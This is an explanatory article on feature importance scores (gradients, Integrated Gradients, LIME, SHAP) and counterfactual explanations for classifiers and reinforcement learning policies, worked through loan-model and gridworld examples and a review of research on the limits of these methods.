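# Feature importance and counterfactual explanations of classifiers and policies, and their limits for sequential behaviour

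## Classifiers, policies and four questions an explanation might answer

Feature importance scores and counterfactual explanations are two ways of explaining what a trained machine-learning model does with an input. A feature importance score measures how much one part of the input, such as the income on a loan application, contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output. For a rejected loan application, it could be the same application with a higher income, which the model would have approved. Researchers developed both methods for classifiers, which label one input at a time, and then applied them to policies, the rules by which game-playing programs, robots and other agents choose one action after another.

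Extending explanation methods from classifiers to policies takes little technical work, but the results can be hard to interpret. A reader can have a fully correct explanation of one action and still not know what the agent is trying to achieve or when it will start to behave differently. Understanding why requires some background in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn policies by trial and error.

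### From one label to a run of actions

A classifier is a function from an input to a label or a score. If it labels a photograph "cat", that label does not affect which photograph it receives next.

A policy belongs to an agent that acts in an environment, and its answers affect what comes next. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves. The example is small enough to describe in full. The agent has to pick up a key of any colour, take it to the lock of the same colour and open the lock. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one brings a large penalty with a small probability.

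The *state* is the situation at one moment. In the gridworld it could list the agent's row and column, the colour of the key it holds, and the positions of the other keys, the locks and the ice. Each entry is a *state feature*. In a video game the features may be pixels. An *action* is a move such as "right". The *transition function* is the environment's rule for producing the next state from the current state and action, and it may involve chance. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action, positive for opening the lock and negative for the accident on the ice. The *policy*, written $\pi$, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run of the agent. Textbooks call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process.

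Many agents observe only part of their situation. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which an agent could see the same view of a door from several places, each of which may need a different action. The state features for such an agent are the parts of what it observes.

Training does not aim at the best next reward. It aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, in which later rewards usually count for less:

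$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* shows that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The *action-value function* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

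The gridworld shows how those numbers matter. Suppose opening the lock gives a reward of 1 and an accident on the ice carries a penalty of 1. The direct route takes 15 steps and crosses one ice square, while the way round takes 17 steps. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100, the direct route is worth about 0.85, which is more than the way round. If the chance is 1 in 20, the direct route is worth less than 0.82, and the way round is better. So the best move in the same state depends on a probability and a penalty that are not among the state features.

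### Why methods for classifiers work on policies at all

At a single step, an agent's policy has the same form as a classifier. Both take a list of features and return one output, which is a label for a classifier and an action for a policy. Gajcin and Dusparic say this is why methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs transfer so easily from classifiers to policies. Saliency maps, which show feature importance as a heat map over an image, have been applied to policies, as have LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for scoring input features. A practical problem is that some of these methods use the classifier's training data, for instance to judge whether an altered input is realistic, and an agent that learns by trial and error has no such fixed data set.

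Some policies are trained as classifiers. In imitation learning, engineers record what an expert does in many states and train an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the problem that the classifier's actions then affect which states it sees next. A classifier that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states an expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average on 100 unrelated inputs, but as a policy it may make as many as ten over 100 steps. This is because one wrong action can put the agent in a state that the expert never visited and the training data doesn't cover, which leads to further errors.

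That theorem is about errors, and it would be a stretch to read it as a theorem about explanations. But it does show that facts about single outputs need not add up to facts about a run. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ (with the rewards left out) shows where the rest comes from:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the starting state and $P$ is the transition function. An explanation of one action concerns only one of the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. It does not cover the other actions or the state transitions between them.

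### Post-hoc or built in, local or global

Explanations of policies differ in when they are produced and how much they cover. A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training, without changing the model. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. A gridworld policy consisting of the rules "with no key, go to the nearest key" and "with a key, go to the lock of its colour" would need little further explanation, whereas a neural network that made exactly the same moves would need a post-hoc one.

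*Local* explanations concern one decision, and *global* ones concern the model's behaviour as a whole. A saliency map for one move is local, while a decision tree that imitates a neural network across all states is global. Gajcin and Dusparic describe one attempt to build such a tree, in which the tree did not match the network's performance, and deeper trees scored better but were harder to read.

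Feature importance scores and counterfactual explanations are usually post-hoc and local. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a local explanation can miss. A music recommender with millions of songs works well, except that it answers one request in ten with the same song. Each of those choices may be sensible on its own, so explaining one of them would not reveal that the recommender picks the song too often.

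### The four questions

One way to judge a method for explaining an agent is to ask which of the following questions it answers.

Feature-level questions:

1. Which features of this input mattered?
2. What change to this input would alter this output?

Task-level questions:

3. What is the agent trying to achieve?
4. What will it do next, and when will its behaviour change?

By definition, feature importance answers question 1 and a counterfactual explanation answers question 2. Neither definition mentions a goal or a later time step, so it takes argument and experiment to determine whether these answers also help with questions 3 and 4.

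Towers, Du and colleagues make much the same distinction in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). Someone debugging an agent may want to know which state features led to a decision, or which changes to the state would produce a different one. They consider it equally important to know how individual actions serve the agent's overall goal, because training optimises the rewards of a whole episode. Knowing which features led to a decision does not necessarily show how it serves that goal. When they showed 100 people saliency maps and asked which of four goals the agent was pursuing, 22.5% of the answers were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

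Towers and colleagues treat an agent's goal as the reward function it was trained on, which has the advantage that experimenters know the right answer. But that reward function may differ from what the designers wanted. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so it can keep cleaning. Someone who answered question 3 from the designers' intentions would misidentify this robot's goal.

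### "Why did you go right?"

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate three answers to a user who sees the agent in their gridworld go right and asks why. One is that the agent picked up the blue key earlier, so it is now on its way to the blue lock. Another is that it is heading for a lock that is still some distance away. The third is that it prefers speed to safety, and the fast route leads over the ice. These answers refer to a past event, a future aim and a preference respectively, and all three can be true of the same move.

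A list of state features could convey some of this, because the past event may well leave a trace in the present state. If the colour of the key in hand is a state feature, a feature importance method can give it a high score, and a counterfactual explanation can report that the agent would have gone up with a red key. If the agent's observation leaves out the key, neither method can refer to it.

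The agent's aim is harder to recover. A high score for the lock's position shows that the move depended on where the lock was, which fits both an agent heading for the lock and one avoiding it. Human readers will usually infer the purpose themselves, and in a world with keys and locks they will usually guess right, but the score does not provide it.

The preference lies in the balance between the penalty, the discount factor and the chance of an accident, as in the arithmetic above, rather than in the state. A user might infer it by moving the ice and watching where the agent goes, which amounts to reasoning from a series of counterfactual states. Even then, a forecast could fail. Suppose the ice becomes five times as slippery after training. The best policy would now go round the ice, but the trained agent has no feature for slipperiness, so it will keep crossing unless it trains again.

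For a policy without memory, the current state completely determines the action, or its probability, and an account of how it does so covers the whole computation. Gajcin and Dusparic's conclusion that the current state features alone cannot fully explain an action is therefore too strong in one sense. But an account of the computation doesn't explain why the agent has this policy and not another, which depends on the rewards, the environment and the training. Users who ask "why did you go right?" often want this second kind of explanation.

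They also accept that features can be enough for some tasks, such as one with a single goal, a single objective and no chance events, where the user knows the goal beforehand. A deterministic game that the agent plays to win comes close to this. For other tasks, they propose redefining counterfactual explanations to allow changes to goals or preferences as well as features.

### What the research field explains

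*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, selected through 2024, and sorts them by what they explain.

| What the method explains | Works | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| The whole policy | 176 | Policies in a readable form, such as decision trees (88) |
| One action | 90 | Feature importance (54) |
| A sequence of steps | 13 | Comparison with an alternative sequence (6) |

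In the feature importance group, he counts 32 works on saliency maps and 15 that use SHAP or LIME. He also includes counterfactual states, which are altered states in which the agent would have acted differently, but finds only five works on them.

The figure for whole policies is somewhat inflated because it includes research that makes some part of the problem readable as a by-product. Of 33 papers on environments with an understandable form, 18 did not have explanation as their main purpose. The figure for sequences is hard to discount. Saulières assumes that it results from the influence of research on classifiers, where most methods explain either one decision or the entire model. He doesn't test this, but it is plausible because a classifier has no sequence of its own actions to explain, so methods borrowed from that research would not include any for explaining sequences.

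There is less evidence on how well the methods work than the number of papers suggests. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly in the field, 55 (23%) compare their explanations with those of another method, and 55 include a user study.

Surveys list few papers on explaining an agent's goals. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys, one of them by Saulières and others, and counted 105 papers on explaining an action and three on explaining what the agent is optimising. The second count is probably too low, because only one of the surveys had a category for objectives and work on goals can be listed under other headings. For example, Saulières puts reward decomposition among the explanations of single actions. This method splits the reward into parts that people can understand and shows which of them favoured an action.

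## How feature importance is computed for a classifier, and what the scores guarantee

Feature importance scores are easiest to understand for a classifier, and a small loan model will serve as the example. Its score is

$$f = 0.02 \times \text{income} - 0.03 \times \text{debt}$$

with both amounts in thousands, and the lender approves any application that scores at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the lender turns her down. Four standard methods can score the contributions of her income and her debt. They don't all give the same numbers, even for a model this simple.

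### The gradient of the output

The gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. In the loan model, these rates are 0.02 for income and −0.03 for debt for every applicant, but in a neural network they vary from input to input. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces all of them in one pass, so this method takes very little compute.

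The gradients depend on the features' units. If income were measured in single dollars, its gradient would be 0.00002, although the lender would make the same decisions. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value removes this problem and gives 0.8 for income and −0.6 for debt.

A more serious drawback appears when the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though it is the only input that affects the output.

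### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by choosing a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

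In the example where the output levels off, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*. If the baseline for the loan model is an average applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10, who scores 0.7, then income gets 0.02 × (40 − 50) = −0.2 and debt gets −0.03 × (20 − 10) = −0.3, which add up to the gap of −0.5. If the baseline is someone with no income and no debt, income gets +0.8 and debt −0.6, which add up to 0.2. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. For images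 with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even if the network relies on the object's dark parts to classify it.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a property called *affine scale invariance*, which requires the scores to stay the same when someone shifts or stretches the input and the baseline and adjusts the model to match. The score of −0.2 for income is therefore the same whether income is measured in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

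Sundararajan and colleagues preferred to justify their method with such properties, or axioms, because they distrusted experiments. If a researcher scrambles the highest-scoring pixels and the output falls, the reason may be that those pixels mattered, or that the network had never seen an image like the scrambled one. One of their axioms, *implementation invariance*, requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP satisfies this axiom, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not. Those two methods pass the output back through the network layer by layer using their own rules, so the scores can depend on the network's internal structure.

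Several proofs show that Integrated Gradients is the only method satisfying some list of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof considers only a class of methods fixed in advance, so the proofs show less than they seem to.

### LIME

LIME approximates the model near one input with a linear model. It draws samples around the input, runs the model on each and fits a linear function to the outputs, with a penalty on large coefficients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses 100 samples from a normal distribution centred on the input. The coefficients of the linear function are the scores. For the loan model, LIME would return scores close to 0.02 and −0.03.

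LIME needs no gradients, so it also works when the lender publishes only its decisions. In that case the gradient would be zero for nearly every applicant, since a small change in income rarely turns a rejection into an approval. LIME can give nonzero coefficients, but only if its samples include some approved applications. The nearest ones are a little over 8 thousand away from the applicant, if both income and debt change. If the samples spread over only one thousand, practically all of them are rejections and both coefficients come out as zero. With a spread of 20 thousand, income gets a positive coefficient and debt a negative one. The user has to decide how local the explanation should be, and that decision can determine whether a feature seems to matter.

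### Shapley values and SHAP

The fourth method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. Any two parties together have a majority. If the parties join a coalition one after another, there are six possible orders. Party C turns a minority into a majority when it joins second, which it does in two of the six. The same is true of A and B, so each party has a Shapley value of ⅓, regardless of its number of seats.

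In general, let $F$ be the set of players and $v(C)$ the payoff that a subset $C$ achieves. The Shapley value of player $i$ is its average contribution over all orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F| - |C| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to a model's output. The players are the features, and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known. For the loan model, we replace unknown values with the population means of 50 and 10. For a linear model, this gives the same result as averaging over the whole population. The score is 0.7 with nothing known, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 with only income known, 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 with only debt known, and 0.2 with both known. Revealing income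 lowers the score by 0.2 and revealing debt lowers it by 0.3, in either order. The Shapley values are therefore −0.2 for income and −0.3 for debt, the same as Integrated Gradients gave with the average applicant as baseline.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give different results when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each feature ½, because whichever feature is second to change from its baseline value to its input value raises the minimum from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

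Shapley proved that his values are the only ones that satisfy four axioms. For a classifier they require the following:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- *Linearity*: if a lender averages two models, each feature's score is the average of its scores in the two.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set of known features get the same score.
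- *Nullity*: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.

Beechey and colleagues mistakenly describe nullity as a consequence of efficiency, linearity and symmetry. Dividing the gap of −0.5 equally among all the fields on the application form would satisfy all three, but it would give a share to fields that the model never reads.

Exact computation quickly becomes impossible because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Programs therefore sample some of the subsets or treat blocks of pixels as single features.

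### How to fill in what is unknown

The axioms specify how to divide the gap, but not what the model's output should be when a feature is unknown. That depends on the *reference distribution*, the inputs from which the method draws substitute values. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a poorer group whose mean income is 30 and mean debt 25. Its mean score is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. Her income now gets +0.2 and her debt +0.15.

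| Method | Compared with | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME (approximately) | – | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Gradient × input | – | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Income 0, debt 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Income 50, debt 10 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| SHAP | Population, means 50 and 10 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| SHAP | Poorer group, means 30 and 25 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Every row uses the same model and applicant. The scores explain her distance from a reference, not from the 0.5 threshold she needed to reach for approval.

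Even with a fixed reference population, there are two common ways to draw the unknown values. *Marginal* sampling draws them without regard to the known ones. *Conditional* sampling draws them only from cases that match the known ones. If $x_C$ are the known values and $X_{\bar C}$ the unknown features, then

$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_C, X_{\bar C}) \mid X_C = x_C\bigr]$$

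The difference is easiest to see in a model that uses only one of two correlated features, $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$. Let $X_1$ be the applicant's income and $X_2$ the value of their home, both measured in standard deviations from the mean, with a correlation of 0.8. The applicant is one standard deviation above the mean on both. Under marginal sampling, learning the home's value doesn't change the model's expected output, so income gets a score of 1 and home value gets 0.

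Under conditional sampling, learning that the home is valuable raises the expected income to 0.8, assuming expected income rises linearly with home value. If the home is added first, the contributions are 0.8 for the home and 0.2 for income. If income is added first, they are 1 for income and 0 for the home. The averages are 0.6 for income and 0.4 for the home, even though the model never uses home value. This doesn't break the nullity axiom, which concerns $v$, because home value does change $v$ under conditional sampling. But a user would be wrong to conclude from the 0.4 that the model uses home value.

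Conditional sampling suits someone who wants to know whether decisions track home values, even indirectly, while marginal sampling suits someone who wants to know what the model does with each field. But marginal sampling combines values that rarely occur together, such as a tiny income and a mansion, so the scores depend on how the model handles cases that may never have appeared in its training data. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that most users of SHAP rely on the marginal version because it is much easier to estimate.

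### From the scores to the model's behaviour

A higher income would help the rejected applicant, but she might read her income score of −0.2 as meaning the opposite. The score is negative only because she earns less than average. If she knew that the model was linear and that the mean income was 50, she could divide −0.2 by −10, the difference between her income and the mean, and recover the slope of 0.02. Without that knowledge, she can't tell from the score whether a higher income would help or hurt her.

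Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a user who wants to decide between two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near some input, for instance rising or falling, and who has only the importance scores to go on. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second. Each is taken for the model on which the user does worst. If the scores come from any method that is complete and linear, then

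$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. Here "linear" means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal sampling are both linear in this sense. SHAP with conditional sampling is not linear when features are correlated, as the home that scored 0.4 shows, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

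Two further conditions apply. First, the reference distribution must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and a single training example there is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

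The idea of the proof fits in an example with income as the only feature. The applicant earns 40, and in the reference population half the people earn 40 and half earn 80. Completeness forces the score to be

$$f(40) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(40) + f(80)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(40) - f(80)\bigr)$$

Suppose two models both output 0.5 at incomes of 40 and 80. As income increases from 40, one model's output rises and the other's falls, before both return to 0.5 at 80. Income gets a score of 0 in both models, although a small pay rise from 40 would increase one output and decrease the other. Changing the output at 80 can produce any score without changing the model's behaviour near 40. The linearity condition extends the argument to models with many features, since some of those models depend on only one.

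This result covers the worst case, and a trained network may not be the worst case. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues first took the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and showed that for suitable reference distributions the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of them. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images. They shifted single features of 20 test examples up and down by as much as 10% of the feature's range and measured how the outputs changed. Then they checked whether the scores could predict which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

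SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, no method did much better than chance.

The scores fail to predict the direction partly because the experiment treats a high score as a sign that raising the feature will raise the output, as some published applications do. This interpretation would fail even for a linear model, where a SHAP score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. A better-informed reader could still recover the coefficient exactly. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a common way of using the scores, but weaker evidence about how much information they contain.

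The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then put it to the model. Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would help can submit the same application with several higher incomes. They also calculate how many queries it takes to find out whether a feature has any effect. Suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the input, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Then $n$ random queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect the effect with probability

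$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Without the bound $L$, the effect could fall in an arbitrarily narrow gap between the queries and be missed. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries detect the effect with a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate it at roughly 20,000.

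### How much one explanation can reveal

Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation gives the user any substantial information about the model. They start with all the functions that the user considers possible and that agree with the model's output on the given input. The explanation rules out every function that would have produced a different explanation. They call an explanation *informative* if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity than the starting set. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

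Any reduction counts, so this is a weak requirement. Even so, gradients are not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP scores are not informative if the user knows only that it is a decision tree. Gradients fail because a ripple added to the loan model can be too small to change any applicant's score noticeably, yet narrow and steep enough to mostly determine the gradient at any one applicant. The gradient at a single point is therefore compatible with almost any behaviour a short distance away.

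Local explanations become informative once the user knows the model is simple, for example that a decision tree is shallow or that a function has small gradients and little curvature. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such properties, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would satisfy the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by some automated decisions a right to an explanation.

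It is less clear what this means for a particular neural network, since training doesn't pick at random from all differentiable functions. Trained networks may be simple enough for a gradient to reveal a good deal about them, as the better results on tabular data suggest. But a single score can't show that a network is this simple, so users who rely on that need evidence from another source.

### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

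Another worry is that saliency maps might hardly depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that some maps look much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model, and introduces two tests for this problem.

In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that shows what the network has learned should change considerably in both tests. The networks ranged from a small one trained on handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large image classifier.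 The researchers measured the similarity between maps using methods that included rank correlation and a standard index of structural similarity.

Gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided backpropagation produces sharper pictures by setting negative values to zero as it sends the gradient back through the network. It failed the test because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random.

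For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the absolute values remained similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. This happens because the formula multiplies the gradient by the input (minus the baseline), so the object's outline remains visible even when the gradient is noise. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because a viewer can't tell from a heat map what the scores add up to.

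Later studies confirmed parts of this and disputed others. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that leave the gradient unmodified produce different maps when the network's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had distorted the original results. In a picture that contains only a digit, even an untrained network may respond most strongly to the digit, so its map can look much like the correct map for the trained network.

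They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found problems with the scoring. Maps of pure noise do extremely well in the test because two random maps have nothing in common. But an accurate map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomized. For example, if the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of lawn, the lawn can't affect the output, however the layers above them change.

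They also ran a competing test in which they blurred patches of the image and checked whether blurring the high-scoring patches changed the output most. Guided backpropagation clearly beat both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. This test isn't decisive either, because the training data may not have included blurred patches like these, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues had raised years earlier.

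Both critiques accept that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. But a method can fail the tests because of the images or the layers left intact, and noise can pass them, so the tests are a poor way to rank methods. The finding that holds up best is that people can take a map for a sensible explanation even when the network it explains is partly random.

### Scores that change when the model is retrained

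Scores can also change when a model is retrained on the same data with the same method. If two features carry nearly the same information, the model can rely on either, and the random seed may decide which. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that rankings based on SHAP scores averaged over many inputs were unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets, and that two interchangeable features can swap places in up to half of all retrainings. A lender that retrains its model might therefore name income as the main reason for its decisions one month and debt-to-income ratio the next.

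Their preprint also contains a theorem that no ranking can match each trained model, stay the same across retrainings and avoid ties. This is close to true by definition, because two models that rank the features differently can't share one correct ranking. The preprint also misstates a result by Bilodeau and colleagues. It says they proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but their theorem is about methods that have both.

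The observation is plausible and easy to check by retraining a model a few times. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This gives stable scores for the models that the data tend to produce. But an applicant who wants to know why one particular model turned her down would need that model's own scores, even though they can change when the model is retrained.

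### Limits that a policy inherits

These problems arise even for a single input and a single output, so they also affect a score for one action of an agent. For example, how much the key's colour mattered when the agent in the gridworld went right depends on what it means not to know the colour. It could mean that every colour is equally likely, or that each colour is as likely as it usually is for a key carried by an agent on that square. In the second case, the colour could get a high score even if the policy never used it.

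A positive score for the lock's position would not show whether the agent would still go right if the lock were one square further away.

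## How counterfactual explanations are found for a classifier

The rejected loan applicant could not tell from her importance scores whether a higher income would help her, but she could tell from a counterfactual explanation. If her income had been 55 instead of 40, with the same debt of 20, she would have scored 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the lender would have approved her. Finding this score does not require approximating the model, because it is the model's output for a different application.

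*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the definition that later work builds on. A counterfactual explanation states that the model returned score $p$ because certain variables had the values $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and that it would have returned $p'$ if they had had the values $v_1', v_2', \dots$ and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. The idea comes from philosophers such as David Lewis, who analysed statements about what would have happened in terms of the closest possible world. The explanation describes only the model, which may be wrong about the world. If a lender's model gave higher scores to people with a certain star sign, a counterfactual that changed the applicant's date of birth would be correct, even if star signs had no bearing on repayment.

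### The search

To find a counterfactual $x'$ for an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, Wachter and colleagues solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired output, $d$ is the distance from the original input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They suggest the distance

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

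where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$. To calculate it for income, we find the median income, work out how far each person is from it, and take the median of those distances. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much.

The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point for $x'$ and a small $\lambda$.
2. Keep the model fixed and adjust $x'$ by gradient descent until the sum stops falling. Training works the same way, except that it adjusts the model's weights and keeps the data fixed.
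3. If the output is still too far from $y'$, increase $\lambda$ and return to step 2.
4. Repeat the search from other starting points and keep the best result, since gradient descent can get stuck.

For the loan applicant, suppose the deviations are 15 for income and 5 for debt, and the target is 0.5. When $\lambda$ is below about 5.6, the sum is smallest if nothing changes. At $\lambda = 10$ the best income is 46.7, at 100 it is 54.2 and at 1,000 it is 54.9. The best income approaches 55 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, and an applicant who earned 54.9 would still be rejected. The search therefore needs a target slightly above the threshold.

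Gradient descent needs a model whose output changes smoothly. For decision trees, some programs use mixed-integer programming, which handles yes-or-no choices exactly but can be slow. Another method, growing spheres, needs only the model's decisions. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, it samples inputs at increasing distances from the original until one gets a different label, then resets features to their original values where it can.

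### How the distance measure chooses the explanation

Cutting the applicant's debt from 20 to 10 also gives a score of 0.5. If the deviations are 15 for income and 5 for debt, the income change has a distance of 15/15 = 1 and the debt change a distance of 10/5 = 2, so the search returns the income change. If both deviations were 10, the distances would be 1.5 and 1, and the search would return the debt change. The result changes because the spread of other people's incomes and debts is different, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

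The nearest counterfactual also depends on the form of the distance. Minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to put the whole change into one feature, while minimising the sum of squared changes tends to spread it across features. With the squared distance and deviations of 15 and 5, the nearest counterfactual would be an income of 52 and a debt of 18.

Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance mattered more for a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would make the network predict an average grade. With plain squared distances, one student's grade-point average had to fall from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade points have a much narrower range than exam scores, but the distance counted a point on either scale equally. When they scaled each feature's difference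 by its spread, the grade-point average fell only to 3.5 and the exam score fell from 48 to 33.1. With the distance based on median deviations, only the exam score changed, to 32.4.

In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for both black students among the five examples changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the network ignored it, because each counterfactual shows only one change sufficient to alter the classifier's output and may omit any number of other features that matter. For example, the loan applicant's counterfactual with an income of 55 leaves debt unchanged, although the model certainly uses debt.

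### What makes a counterfactual a good one

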